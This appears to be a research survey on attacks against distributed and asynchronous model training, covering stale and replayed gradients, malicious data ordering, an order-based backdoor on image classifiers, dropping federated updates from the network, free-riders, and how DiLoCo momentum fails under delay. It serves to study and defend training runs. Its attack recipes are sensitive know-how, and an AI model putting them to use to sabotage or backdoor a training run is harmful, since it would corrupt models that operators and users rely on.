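Keeping the step size on the parameter server stops the two attacks that use an old step size, because pausing the server pauses the whole run. Many systems already do this, but in Chiron, a system for training inside SGX enclaves, the workers keep the step size themselves. In shared memory, making all threads wait for each other after every pass over the data has a similar effect. Server control may not fully protect DiLoCo, because a pseudo-gradient already contains the worker's local steps. If the workers reduce their step size during a run, a pseudo-gradient held from before the reduction would arrive at the old scale, even though the server controls the outer optimizer. This follows from the algorithm, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues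 did not test it.

A parameter server does not stop the attack with many old gradients. A limit on staleness can help if it is lower than the number of attacking threads. If the server receives 100 gradients in a row that were all computed from the same model version and applies only those with staleness below 10, it discards 90 of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warn that the limit needs careful tuning.

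They are more doubtful about Byzantine-robust training, which tolerates a limited number of malicious workers, because an operating system can control every thread. Hiding which images a thread reads would remove the information that the targeted attacks need, but doing this thoroughly requires a sort whose memory accesses reveal nothing, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. They conclude that existing defences do not block all the known attacks, and that more attacks probably exist.

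### Clean data in a chosen order

Shumailov and colleagues study an attacker who sits between the stored data and the training program, for example in the file system or in the software that draws random samples. All the images and labels are genuine. In the main version, the attacker can't see the model but sees the data as it passes and trains a small substitute model on it. The attacker only records the data during the first pass, then from the second pass onwards ranks it by the substitute's loss and supplies it in a chosen order, such as from lowest loss to highest or alternating between the two ends.

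The attacker can reorder whole batches or regroup the examples into new batches. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four chosen orders, with batches of 32 examples. AGNews is a collection of news texts, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder.

| What the attacker does | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reorders whole batches, reusing those from the first pass | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
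| Reorders whole batches, newly drawn for each pass | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
| Regroups examples from the first pass | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

After regrouping started, the image models did little better than guessing. The figures in the table understate the damage because they describe the best version from each run, which for regrouping came from the first pass, before the attack began.

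Reordering whole batches appears to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 or 12 points, but by only about one point when the program draws new batches for each pass. New batches bring new random crops and rotations of the images, which help a model cope with images it hasn't seen. No published run reuses the same batches in random order, so the lack of new crops and rotations may explain much of the larger drop. The figures come from single runs, and the image results typically vary by 1 to 3 points, so the effect of order alone is hard to tell from chance.

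Whole batches are harder to exploit because averaging makes them alike. The paper's theory for one parameter and normally distributed gradients guarantees that ordering from high to low increases the harmful term if

σ/μ ≥ √π · (M/m − 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and m and M are the lowest and highest curvature. If the curvature varies by 20%, σ must be at least 0.35 times μ. Averaging 32 independent examples leaves μ unchanged and divides σ by about 5.7. In a test with a straight-line fit, ordering single points by their error kept the parameters swinging around the right answer, while batches of just four let them settle.

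Reordering the data in a single pass can still do lasting damage. In an attack on only the tenth pass of a 100-pass run, some orders set the model back severely. The most damaging order filled each batch with images of a single class. Ordering whole batches from low loss to high still left accuracy 3% lower at the end of the run.

The most precise attack plants a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an image carries a particular mark. The attacker calculates the gradient that marked images would produce, then searches random batches of clean images for one with a similar gradient. When the attacker had full access to the model and used batches of 32, a flag-like mark produced the chosen answer on 91% of test images, compared with 99.7% when the attacker put marked images into the training data. The rate fell to 56% when the attacker used a substitute model, and a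 mark made of nine white lines reached only 34% even with full access. This attack selects data as well as ordering it, because some images may appear repeatedly and others not at all.

### From batches to updates

An attacker who can reorder only finished updates has much less freedom than one who can reorder data. Each worker has already combined its examples into one gradient, so a relay can't regroup them. The closest comparison is the attack on newly drawn whole batches, the mildest in the table.

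An attacker who reorders updates also has fewer possible orders to choose from than one who reorders data. The data attacker can sort all 1,563 batches of 32 in one pass over CIFAR-10. In the asynchronous loop with eight workers, an attacker can hold and sort at most eight updates at a time, and holding all eight stops the run.

Theory suggests that sorting the examples does limited damage when each must still appear once per pass. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyzes this attack for problems in which one set of variables minimizes a quantity while another maximizes it. After enough passes K, the dominant term in the error bound still shrinks roughly as 1/K², so the attacker slows training without preventing it. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can drop or repeat updates.

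### What encrypted traffic reveals

A network attacker who wants to steer a model towards a chosen result must be able to infer something about an update's contents from its visible sender, size or timing. Size reveals little unless workers compress their gradients, because uncompressed gradients for the same model are usually the same size whatever data produced them.

If the random seed is public, an attacker who also knows the dataset and how the program assigns data to workers can count a worker's messages to work out which examples went into each update, even if the messages are encrypted. *Game of Threads* shows that knowing the labels in a batch is enough to choose harmful updates, although its strongest attacks also relied on the old step size. A secret seed would prevent the attacker from identifying examples this way, with almost no overhead.

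If all sites draw from the same well-mixed data, an attacker can gain little from chance imbalances between DiLoCo updates. In a batch of 64, the share of a label that makes up 10% of the data typically varies by 3.8 percentage points. A pseudo-gradient covering 500 such batches is computed from 32,000 examples, so the share varies by only 0.17 points.

When sites hold different data, an attacker can choose which updates to target just by knowing who sent them. If only one site trains on Finnish text, the attacker can identify the updates that carry Finnish without decrypting them. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) tested a related attack that drops updates. In federated learning, many clients train on their own private data and a server averages their results in rounds. The attacker couldn't read the encrypted updates but could see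 which clients took part in each round. The attacker also received the shared model every round, for instance by joining as a client, and had sample data for one target class.

After each round, the attacker measured how much the shared model had improved on the target class and credited that improvement to every client that took part. Over many rounds, the clients with the highest average credit were likely to hold data for that class. In a test on the DBPedia text dataset, 15 of 60 clients held data for the target class, and after 70 rounds the method correctly identified nearly 12 of them on average.

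The attacker started dropping updates after 30 rounds. Blocking five selected clients reduced accuracy on the target class from 53% to 6%, while blocking five random clients left it at 54%. Across the encrypted tests, overall accuracy fell by about 1% on average, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. The attack was much weaker on handwritten digits, where blocking five clients reduced accuracy on the target class from 80% to 78%.

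This is the closest evidence for steering a model from the network, but Severi and colleagues tested dropping rather than reordering, and their attacker needed the model as well as the traffic. An outsider would not normally receive the model in a private run between a company's own data centers, but could still act on outside knowledge of what each site trains on. The example with batches A and B suggests that favoring one site's data by order alone would work best near the end of a run. However, step sizes are often smallest then, and the effect shrinks with the square of the step size.

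### Later attacks and defences

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits a small network trained on first, to push many of its units towards permanently outputting zero. Test accuracy after five passes over the data was 95.04%, against 95.93% without the attack. The attacker had full access to the model, and the researchers ran each condition only once. Ordering 50 examples lowered accuracy less than ordering 20 did, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these small differences.

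*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a defence that requires the trainer to use a verifiably random order for the training data. The order depends on the dataset, so changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order. This stops the trainer from picking a convenient order and presenting it as random. The defence does not control the order in which updates reach a server, and enforcing a fixed order across all workers would mean waiting for the slow ones again.

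A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication of *Game of Threads*, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which an attacker reorders honest workers' updates in a distributed run. The closest recent work is the flooding attack that Otsuka and colleagues describe.

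## What happens when old updates are sent again?

In a replay attack, an attacker who has recorded one harmful update can resend it as many times as the server will accept it, whereas delay and reordering attacks use each genuine update only once. Both outsiders and dishonest workers can replay updates, and each requires a different defence.

### An outsider's copy and an insider's copy

A relay or network attacker who resends another worker's update can't change its signature or message number, so a server that records past messages can reject the copy.

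That record doesn't stop a Byzantine worker, which can sign its own old update again under a new label and number. The server could also compare the contents with earlier updates, but the worker can defeat an exact comparison by changing a few digits. A worker that can see another worker's update can also send a copy of it under its own name.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) likewise separates attackers who corrupt a client's updates directly from those who intercept them on the way, and focuses on attackers who control clients. The attackers in the experiments below are also all participants, so the case against the outsider's replay relies on calculation.

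### One early gradient, applied again and again

The one-number example from earlier, with the loss f(x) = x²/2 and a step size of 0.1, shows how replay differs from delay. The model now starts at x₀ = 10, so its first gradient is 10, and after about 22 fresh updates it has reached 1. An attacker who recorded the first update now delivers it five more times. Each copy subtracts 0.1 · 10 = 1:

1 → 0 → −1 → −2 → −3 → −4

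The first copy helps because it happens to move the model to the optimum. The other four cause the damage, and a delay attack could not have supplied them. Over all five copies, the loss rises from 0.5 to 8, and the model then needs 14 fresh updates to get back within 1 of the optimum. An attacker who sends the copies just before the end of the run leaves the model no time to recover.

Steady replay has a more lasting effect. Suppose that a fraction ρ of all the updates the server accepts are copies of the first gradient, mixed at random with fresh ones. On average, one step is then

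x(k+1) = x(k) − γ · [(1 − ρ) · x(k) + ρ · x₀]

The model stops moving, on average, where the expression in square brackets is zero:

x = −ρ · x₀ / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, or one replay for every nine genuine updates, the expected resting point is −1.11 instead of 0. With ρ = 0.01 it is −0.10, and with ρ = 0.5 it is −10, as far from the optimum as the model was at the start. The resting point doesn't depend on the step size γ, so reducing γ doesn't correct the error. At ρ = 0.1, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 only narrows the model's fluctuations around −1.11, from a standard deviation of about 0.8 to about 0.25.

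An attacker who starts recording late in the run can do less harm. Near the optimum, a gradient consists mostly of random error from its small sample of data. The errors in fresh gradients differ and average out, but a replayed gradient has the same error every time. If that error has size σ, replaying it moves the resting point by ρσ/(1 − ρ), or 0.11σ for ρ = 0.1. Replaying a varied selection of late gradients would do less harm than repeating one, because their errors would partly cancel.

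A steady delay need not move the resting point. If every gradient is τ versions old, the step is x(k+1) = x(k) − γ · x(k−τ), and the model can rest only at 0, but it may never settle there. With a step size of 0.1, it converges when τ is 15, but when τ is 16 or more it swings more and more widely. A smaller step size fixes this. The delayed gradient shrinks as the model approaches the optimum, whereas the replayed one stays at 10 throughout the run.

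All these figures are calculated for a one-parameter model, not measured in an attack. They assume plain SGD and a server that accepts every copy of an update. An outer optimizer with momentum would also carry part of each repeated update into later steps.

### Gradients a thousand steps old

The closest experiment is in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020). Ten workers synchronously trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, for 140 passes over CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and each worker used ten images per gradient. Four of the workers were dishonest and sent gradients that were 1,000 iterations old, which is two passes over the data. The lag was constant, so they sent a different old gradient at each iteration instead of repeating the same one.

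The experiment compared several rules for combining the ten gradients. Most were older methods that try to exclude malicious updates:

- **Krum** picks the one gradient that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
- **The geometric median**, as implemented here, picks the one gradient with the smallest total distance to all the others.
- **The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
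- **Zeno** tests each gradient on ten images to estimate how much it would reduce the loss, then averages the six best.

The new method, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over a window of one or more passes. It removes any worker whose total is too far from a typical worker's and averages the gradients of the rest. One version uses one three-pass window, and the other uses two windows, of one and six passes.

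| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest workers' gradients only | 91.7% | 68.0% |
| SafeguardSGD, one window | 91.6% | 67.0% |
| SafeguardSGD, two windows | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Krum, with three dishonest workers | 79.3% | 44.9% |
| Zeno | 77.3% | 36.6% |
| Geometric median | 74.4% | 36.3% |
| Krum, with four dishonest workers | 61.8% | 31.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 29.4% | 4.0% |

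SafeguardSGD caught none of the dishonest workers. It averaged all ten gradients, including the four old ones, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues report no loss of performance. That fits the CIFAR-10 result, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.0 to 1.6 points below the ideal. Each figure is the best of three runs with different starting step sizes, so differences this small may mean little.

They conclude that the attack is not very strong, because an old gradient is still partly correct. The one-number example is consistent with this. If six of ten gradients are fresh and four are old, the fresh ones always outweigh the old ones, and with a step size of 0.1 the model settles at 0 however long the delay is. If the four workers sending old gradients repeated the first gradient instead, the model would settle at −6.67.

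### Why filtering did worse than averaging

Krum and the geometric median each keep one gradient out of ten. The server then takes a step based on 10 images instead of 100, which makes the random error about three times as large. The gradient it keeps also sometimes comes from a dishonest worker. Averaging all ten gradients includes the four old ones but also the six fresh ones.

Zeno chose each old gradient 63% of the time and each fresh one 58% of the time. Choosing six at random would give 60% for both, so its test on ten images barely distinguished them. On average, Zeno's six gradients included about 3.5 fresh ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues blame this small number for Zeno's lower accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation. In another test, where the dishonest workers trained on swapped labels, Zeno again chose six workers effectively at random, yet it reached 91.7% accuracy on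 CIFAR-10.

The results table also gives no accuracy for the older methods without an attack, so some of their lost accuracy may be due to the methods themselves. The swapped-label attack can serve as a rough baseline because it did not reduce SafeguardSGD's accuracy. Under that attack, Krum and the geometric median both reached about 83% on CIFAR-10, and the coordinate-wise median reached 32%. Compared with these results, the old gradients lowered Krum's accuracy by about 21 points, the geometric median's by about 9 and the coordinate-wise median's by only 2 or 3.

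SafeguardSGD would probably do better against a worker that repeats one fixed gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that an honest worker's random errors add up in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent bias adds up in direct proportion to the number of steps. A repeated gradient is a consistent bias, so its total should eventually cross the threshold. But the server attributes each update to the worker named on it, so an outsider who managed to replace an honest worker's new gradients with replays could get that worker removed. Both points follow from the algorithm, but the experiments tested neither.

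### Copying another worker's update

A dishonest worker can also do harm by copying a current update. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a "mimic" attack in which all the dishonest workers copy the updates of the same honest worker, so that its data count several times over. With 20 honest workers and 5 dishonest ones, the copied worker's share of the average rises from 5% to 24%.

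This matters most when workers hold different data. Suppose ten honest workers report +1 for some parameter and ten report −1, so the true average is 0. If five dishonest workers each copy one of the +1 reports, the server receives fifteen reports of +1 and ten of −1. The average moves to 0.2, but the median jumps to +1. A rule that selects the most typical update therefore reacts far more strongly to the copies than a plain average does.

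The attackers choose which worker to copy by observing the honest updates for about one pass over the data and finding the direction in which those updates differ most. They then copy the worker whose updates lie furthest in that direction. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest workers and 5 dishonest ones. They ran one version in which every worker had a similar mixture of digits, and another in which they sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so most workers had only one or two digits.

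| Rule | Similar data | Different digits | Different digits, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Centered clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result away from a starting guess. The paper proposes bucketing as a fix. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in pairs and applies the rule to the averages, which differ less from one another than single updates do. However, a malicious update also corrupts any honest update it is averaged with. Bucketing restored the geometric median's accuracy almost fully, but Krum still classified barely half the digits correctly.

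Krum probably did worst because it picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and the five copies and their original are at zero distance from each other. Some accuracy would be lost even without an attacker. In a separate test with no dishonest workers and very unequal numbers of each digit, the coordinate-wise median reached 80% accuracy when workers held different digits, compared with 98% when their data were similar. The mimic experiment has no attack-free run on the same data, so it doesn't show how much damage the copying alone did.

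Karimireddy and colleagues write that a server cannot filter out the copies because they look exactly like a real worker's updates. However, a server could check for identical updates within a round, since honest workers with different random batches would almost never produce them. The attackers would then have to add some noise to their copies. They would also need to see the honest worker's update before the round closes. The paper assumes that dishonest workers may know everything about the others, but encrypted connections would normally prevent them from seeing the update.

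An outsider could produce a mild form of the same imbalance by duplicating a worker's update within a round, if the server counted both copies. In a DiLoCo run with eight workers, one duplicate would raise that worker's share of the average from 1/8 to 2/9. These figures are calculated from the averaging rule, and no published DiLoCo experiment appears to have tested the effect.

### Free-riders who resend what the server sent them

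*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a client that can't see the other clients' updates can still estimate their sum for the previous round by subtracting its own contribution from the shared model. Free-riders use this kind of information. They are participants in federated learning who have no data, or don't want to use computing time, but still want the finished model or a payment for taking part.

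*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) describes one such method, the delta weights attack. The free-rider subtracts the newest shared model from the one before it and submits the difference as its own update. That difference is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round, multiplied by the server's step size η, so the free-rider is replaying the whole group's work.

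The effect on training is much milder than that of repeating one early gradient. If free-riders make up a fraction p of the clients, the server's formula becomes

M(j+1) = M(j) − η(1 − p) · ḡ(j) + ηp · [M(j) − M(j−1)]

where M(j) is the shared model in round j and ḡ(j) is the honest clients' average update. The last term carries part of the previous step into the next one, which is exactly what momentum does. In the basic set-up of Lin and colleagues, with one free-rider among 100 clients, the added momentum is at most 1% for a step size of 1 or less. They also considered larger numbers of free-riders, and the added momentum would grow with the free-riders' share. The replay also leaves the resting point unchanged, because M(j) − M(j−1) is zero once the model stops moving.

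Lin and colleagues studied detection rather than damage. They trained on MNIST and examined the updates with DAGMM, a neural network for finding unusual items in a collection. DAGMM detected a free-rider that submitted random numbers, even when the numbers had a realistic spread. It also worked well on the delta weights attack when η was close to 1, but it failed when η was small. In that case, the numbers in the fake update varied much less than those in honest updates, so Lin and colleagues built a new detector that also measures this spread.

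They assumed that the server keeps no history of clients' updates. But a server that saved only its previous model could calculate the same difference and recognize an exact replay at once. A free-rider would need to add noise to escape this check.

*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) studies an even simpler method, in which the free-rider returns the shared model unchanged. The server can easily detect this, so the paper also tests versions with added noise that shrinks over time. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the loss, the shared model still converges on average to the one the honest clients would have produced alone.

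The experiments used five honest clients, with free-riders accounting for 15%, 50% or 90% of the declared data. The tasks included recognizing images and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Training was slightly slower with 50% free-riders and extremely slow with 90%, when the loss did not converge within the planned number of rounds. Final accuracy was still similar in every case because honest training reached its final level early.

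Free-riders who return the model unchanged slow training, but they don't pull the shared model towards a wrong answer. Suppose the honest clients alone would halve the distance to the optimum in each round. If unchanged models make up half of the average, each round removes only a quarter of the distance, and halving it takes 2.4 rounds. With 90% free-riders, each round removes 5%, and halving the distance takes 13.5 rounds.

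Fraboni and colleagues note that defences based on finding outliers are poorly suited to catching free-riders, whose updates are designed to match the shared model. Their free-riders also wanted a good final model, so they had a reason to avoid harming it. An attacker who wants to ruin the training run would choose what to resend quite differently.

### Tests on current systems

More recent papers on malicious updates rarely discuss replay. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, describes several attacks in which dishonest clients compute new updates that do damage while staying close to the honest ones. A short search in October 2026 found no experiment that replays genuine updates in DiLoCo or another current low-communication system, but one may exist.

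## How well does DiLoCo-style training tolerate stale updates?

DiLoCo tolerates missing updates and delays of a few local steps well. But with its standard outer optimizer, training broke down in recent tests when updates arrived four or more rounds late. The main cause is momentum, which also makes a single replayed update count several times. Researchers set the delays in all of these tests, and no test involved an attacker.

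### The outer step with momentum

In each DiLoCo round t, the server averages the workers' pseudo-gradients into Δ(t). Each pseudo-gradient usually covers 500 local steps. The workers take these steps with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

The outer optimizer, SGD with Nesterov momentum, keeps a running total m of past pseudo-gradients and uses it in every step:

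m(t) = 0.9 · m(t−1) + Δ(t)

x(t) = x(t−1) − 0.7 · [Δ(t) + 0.9 · m(t)]

This form is slightly rearranged from the one in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024). The outer step size of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9 come from Douillard and colleagues, who found this setting very robust and used it in all their experiments.

### Why one pseudo-gradient counts seven times

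Suppose a pseudo-gradient of length 1 arrives when the momentum is zero, and all later pseudo-gradients are zero. The model moves by 0.7 · (1 + 0.9) = 1.33 in the first round. The pseudo-gradient remains in the momentum, so the model moves another 0.57 in the second round, 0.51 in the third, and 10% less in each round after that. In total it moves by

0.7 · [1 + 0.9 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …)] = 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7

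The model covers half of this distance within six rounds and 90% within 21. If the server accepts a replay of the same pseudo-gradient, the model moves by another seven times the pseudo-gradient's length.

Averaging reduces the effect of each update. In a synchronous round with eight workers, each pseudo-gradient has a weight of 1/8 and moves the model by 7/8 of its length. If an asynchronous server applies each update alone, the update moves the model by 7 times its length, unless the server scales it down.

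Later genuine updates also correct part of the error. In the one-parameter example from earlier sections, if each round of local training covers 10% of the distance to the optimum, a replay that arrives at full weight when the model is at the optimum pushes it at most 1.96 lengths away before the workers' new updates bring it back. If each round covers 1% of the distance, the maximum is 4.1 lengths.

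An operator who discovers the replay one round later has to restore the momentum as well as the model. If the operator restores only the model, the momentum will still move it by the remaining 5.67 of the seven lengths over later rounds.

In ordinary asynchronous SGD, the server applies each gradient once, with a small step size. A DiLoCo message, by contrast, already carries hundreds of steps of work, and momentum amplifies it. Douillard and colleagues reduce the workers' step size during a run, which shrinks the pseudo-gradients, so they keep the outer step size at 0.7 throughout. An early pseudo-gradient replayed near the end would therefore be much larger than the genuine ones around it.

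A replay would work differently in Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a server that collects pieces of the learners' models and computes the pseudo-gradient itself, by comparing them with its own previous version. If the server accepted an old piece, the difference would point back towards the old model and grow with how far the model had moved since. With eight equally weighted learners, the old piece would pull the model 17% of the way back in the first outer step, and momentum would add to this in later rounds. All the figures for replay are calculated from the published formulas, not measured.

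### Lost messages and short delays

Douillard and colleagues simulated lost messages by dropping each worker's pseudo-gradient at random with a probability of up to 50%. A worker whose message was lost continued from its own copy of the model. Perplexity rose briefly after some losses, but final perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication, even when the workers held different kinds of text. This is good evidence about unreliable links, but an attacker would choose which messages to drop rather than drop them at random.

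Streaming DiLoCo (2025) introduced a small deliberate delay. It divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, and the workers keep training while the averages are in transit. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Streaming DiLoCo* found negligible loss of quality with an overlap of up to five local steps, which is only a fraction of a round.

Two other variants from 2025 extend the delay to a full round. Delayed DiLoCo applies the average from the previous round, which slows convergence. Eager DiLoCo has each worker replace its own old contribution with its newest one, so only the other workers' contributions are stale. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues note that this improves training but lets the workers' copies of the model drift apart, because each worker applies a slightly different update.

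### Momentum in asynchronous training

Liu and colleagues trained without rounds: four workers of different speeds each sent a pseudo-gradient every 50 local steps, and the server applied each one as it arrived. With plain SGD as the outer optimizer, asynchronous training of a 20-million-parameter language model gave better results than synchronous training. Nesterov momentum improved both, but it helped synchronous training so much more that synchronous training then did better.

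Asynchronous training lagged well behind synchronous training even when all four workers ran at the same speed and finished together, so stale updates from slow workers were only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues explain this with an example in which the server receives four identical pseudo-gradients, g, and its momentum starts at zero. A synchronous server averages them and moves the model by 1.9g times the step size. A server that applies them one after another moves it by 12.1g times the step size, because momentum from each update carries over into the next. Any momentum from earlier rounds would also fade to 66% of its value instead of 90%. Reducing the step size does not correct both effects.

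They also tried three existing remedies for staleness. One multiplied each pseudo-gradient by 1/√(1 + staleness), another did the same and discarded updates with a staleness above 10, and a third estimated how the gradient had changed since the worker began. All three barely helped, so operators may find that damping rules designed for ordinary gradients don't work for pseudo-gradients.

In their own remedy, Delayed Nesterov, the server applies each pseudo-gradient immediately in a plain step but updates the momentum only once every few arrivals, using the average of the buffered pseudo-gradients. Slower workers also take fewer local steps, so that all workers report at about the same time. With models of up to 150 million parameters, the combination matched synchronous training for the same number of updates and took much less time.

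In *Momentum Look-Ahead for Asynchronous Distributed Low-Communication Training*, Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025) use momentum to predict how the model will change. In the version later researchers describe, the server doesn't send a worker the current model, x, but the model it expects to have after the next step, x − 0.7 · 0.9 · m, where m is the momentum. The worker's result should therefore be less out of date when it arrives. Ajanthan and colleagues report that the method consistently beat both synchronous and asynchronous DiLoCo. But the server makes its prediction before the worker starts, so it can't allow for a delay that an attacker adds afterwards.

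### Tests with a fixed delay

The most direct measurements come from Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*. They trained language models with a fixed delay of τ rounds between a worker finishing a pseudo-gradient and the server applying it. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better. A model that assigns every token equal probability would score about 10.83.

| Model and outer optimizer | τ = 0 | τ = 4 | τ = 8 | τ = 16 |
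|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters, Nesterov | 8.04 | 85.4 | 170.9 | 487.6 |
| 25 million, Delayed Nesterov | 5.05 | 7.48 | 8.48 | 10.16 |
| 25 million, gated Adam | 6.79 | 8.30 | 8.46 | 8.96 |
| 1 billion parameters, Nesterov | 9.70 | not given | 241 | 319 |
| 1 billion, gated Adam | 7.48 | not given | 9.94 | 7.44 |

With the published Nesterov settings, the delayed models ended up far worse than guessing. Gated Adam, which Shah and Sun propose, stayed better than guessing at both sizes. Delayed Nesterov, a two-year-old method, did better than gated Adam at delays of 0 and 4 and about as well at 8.

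Momentum was the main cause of the failure. At 1 billion parameters and a delay of 8, reducing the outer step size from 0.7 to 0.1 lowered the loss from 297 to 42.7 in single runs. Removing momentum but keeping the step size at 0.7 gave a loss of 19.0. Making both changes gave an average of 7.56 over three runs, which is better than gated Adam with its default settings, though gated Adam reached 7.20 after similar tuning. An operator could therefore avoid the collapse without a new optimizer, but would get worse results when updates arrive on time, since Douillard and colleagues found that plain SGD performed poorly as the outer optimizer.

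The one-parameter model shows why the delay is so much worse with momentum. Suppose each worker's local steps cover a fraction c of the distance to the optimum, and every update arrives τ rounds late. The table gives the largest c at which training still converges.

| Delay in rounds | Step size 0.7, momentum 0.9 | Step size 0.7, no momentum | Step size 0.1, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
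| 4 | 4.7% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 26% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 14% | 95% |

With momentum and a delay of 8, training diverges if a round of local steps covers more than 2.2% of the distance to the optimum. The outer optimizer tolerates less delay when workers make more progress between messages.

In the same calculation, delays do much less harm when only some updates are late. If an attacker delays one or two of eight workers, and the server averages their old pseudo-gradients with fresh ones from the others, training converges for every c up to 100%, however long the delay. To reproduce the collapse that Shah and Sun measured, an attacker would probably have to delay a large share of the workers, round after round. The calculation assumes that all workers have the same data, so it doesn't account for knowledge lost from a delayed site.

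### How the cosine gate works

Gated Adam multiplies each pseudo-gradient by a weight that depends on its staleness:

w(τ) = ½ · [1 + cos(πτ/32)] · e^(−0.2τ) for τ up to 32, and 0 beyond that

The exponential part reduces the weight by 18% for each additional round of delay. The cosine gate starts at 1, falls to one half at a delay of 16 rounds and reaches zero at 32, so the server ignores anything older.

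| Delay | Exponential part | Cosine part | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.962 | 0.432 |
| 8 | 0.202 | 0.854 | 0.172 |
| 16 | 0.041 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 32 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The server then passes the weighted pseudo-gradient to Adam. Adam keeps running averages of the pseudo-gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second to compute each step. Without the gate, a very old update could inflate the average of the squares and shrink many later steps.

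If every update has the same delay, the gate multiplies every pseudo-gradient by the same number. That number appears in both of Adam's averages and cancels when Adam divides one by the other, so gated Adam should behave almost exactly like plain Adam. Yet with 10 million parameters and a delay of 16, Shah and Sun report a loss of 17.85 for plain Adam and 7.57 for the gated version. They also found no difference between applying the weight before Adam and applying it to the finished step, although the second option should shrink every step to 2% of its size. The delays may have varied between workers, or the program may differ from the printed algorithm. Their convergence proof doesn't explain these results, because it covers an idealized update in which the weight directly shrinks the step.

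The gate should work when one old update arrives among fresh ones, which is the more likely form of attack. At a delay of 16, the old update would count for only 2% of its normal weight. In Shah and Sun's small test with random delays, the gated method was among the best three for each delay pattern. A Byzantine worker could still evade the gate by putting a false version label on its update. Shah and Sun also note that hostile delays could push most weights close to zero and slow training.

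### How far the figures can be trusted

*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* is a preprint in which the company FLock.io tests its own method. Its finding that Nesterov momentum fails under long constant delays is convincing, because the failure appeared in every delayed run at several model sizes and agrees with theory. The figures for the gated method are much weaker evidence.

The runs were very short. At 1 billion parameters, each of two workers took 1,200 local steps, in 150 rounds of 8. A loss of 7.44 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,700, so even the best of these models had learned little. These results don't show whether the gated method would match ordinary training over a full run. The rounds were also much shorter than the usual 500 steps, though a test with 30-step rounds on a smaller model gave a similar ranking.

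The loss of 7.44 at a delay of 16 comes from a single run. It is lower than the loss of 9.94 at a delay of 8, and slightly lower than the 7.48 without delay, which is hard to explain unless chance or unsuitable settings affected the results. The value 7.44 also appears in a table for the 25-million-parameter model, although the paper elsewhere gives that model's average as 8.96. In the survey of smaller models, Eager DiLoCo and Nesterov have identical losses to two decimal places at all four delays, but the losses should differ if the program used Eager DiLoCo's correction.

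Shah and Sun also tested a model with 7 billion parameters, but for only 15 rounds. With a delay of 16 rounds, no update could have arrived before the run ended, which would explain why all four methods designed for stale updates finished with the same two losses, 11.64 and 11.75, both worse than guessing. This test therefore doesn't measure how well those methods handle delay.

The delays came from a queue on a single machine, so the experiment is repeatable but does not include an attacker's reactions. Shah and Sun describe a delay of 16 rounds as an extreme test and expect much shorter delays in real systems.

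### Correcting a stale update block by block

Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, judge a late update by its direction instead of its age. Each worker starts from a predicted model, as in momentum look-ahead. When a worker returns its pseudo-gradient, the server splits it into blocks, one for each weight matrix or similar part of the model, and computes the cosine of the angle between each block and the momentum for the same part. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

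- If the cosine is at least 0.2, the server keeps the block unchanged.
- If it is between 0 and 0.2, the server turns the block towards the momentum without changing its length.
- If it is negative, the server removes up to half of the part that opposes the momentum.

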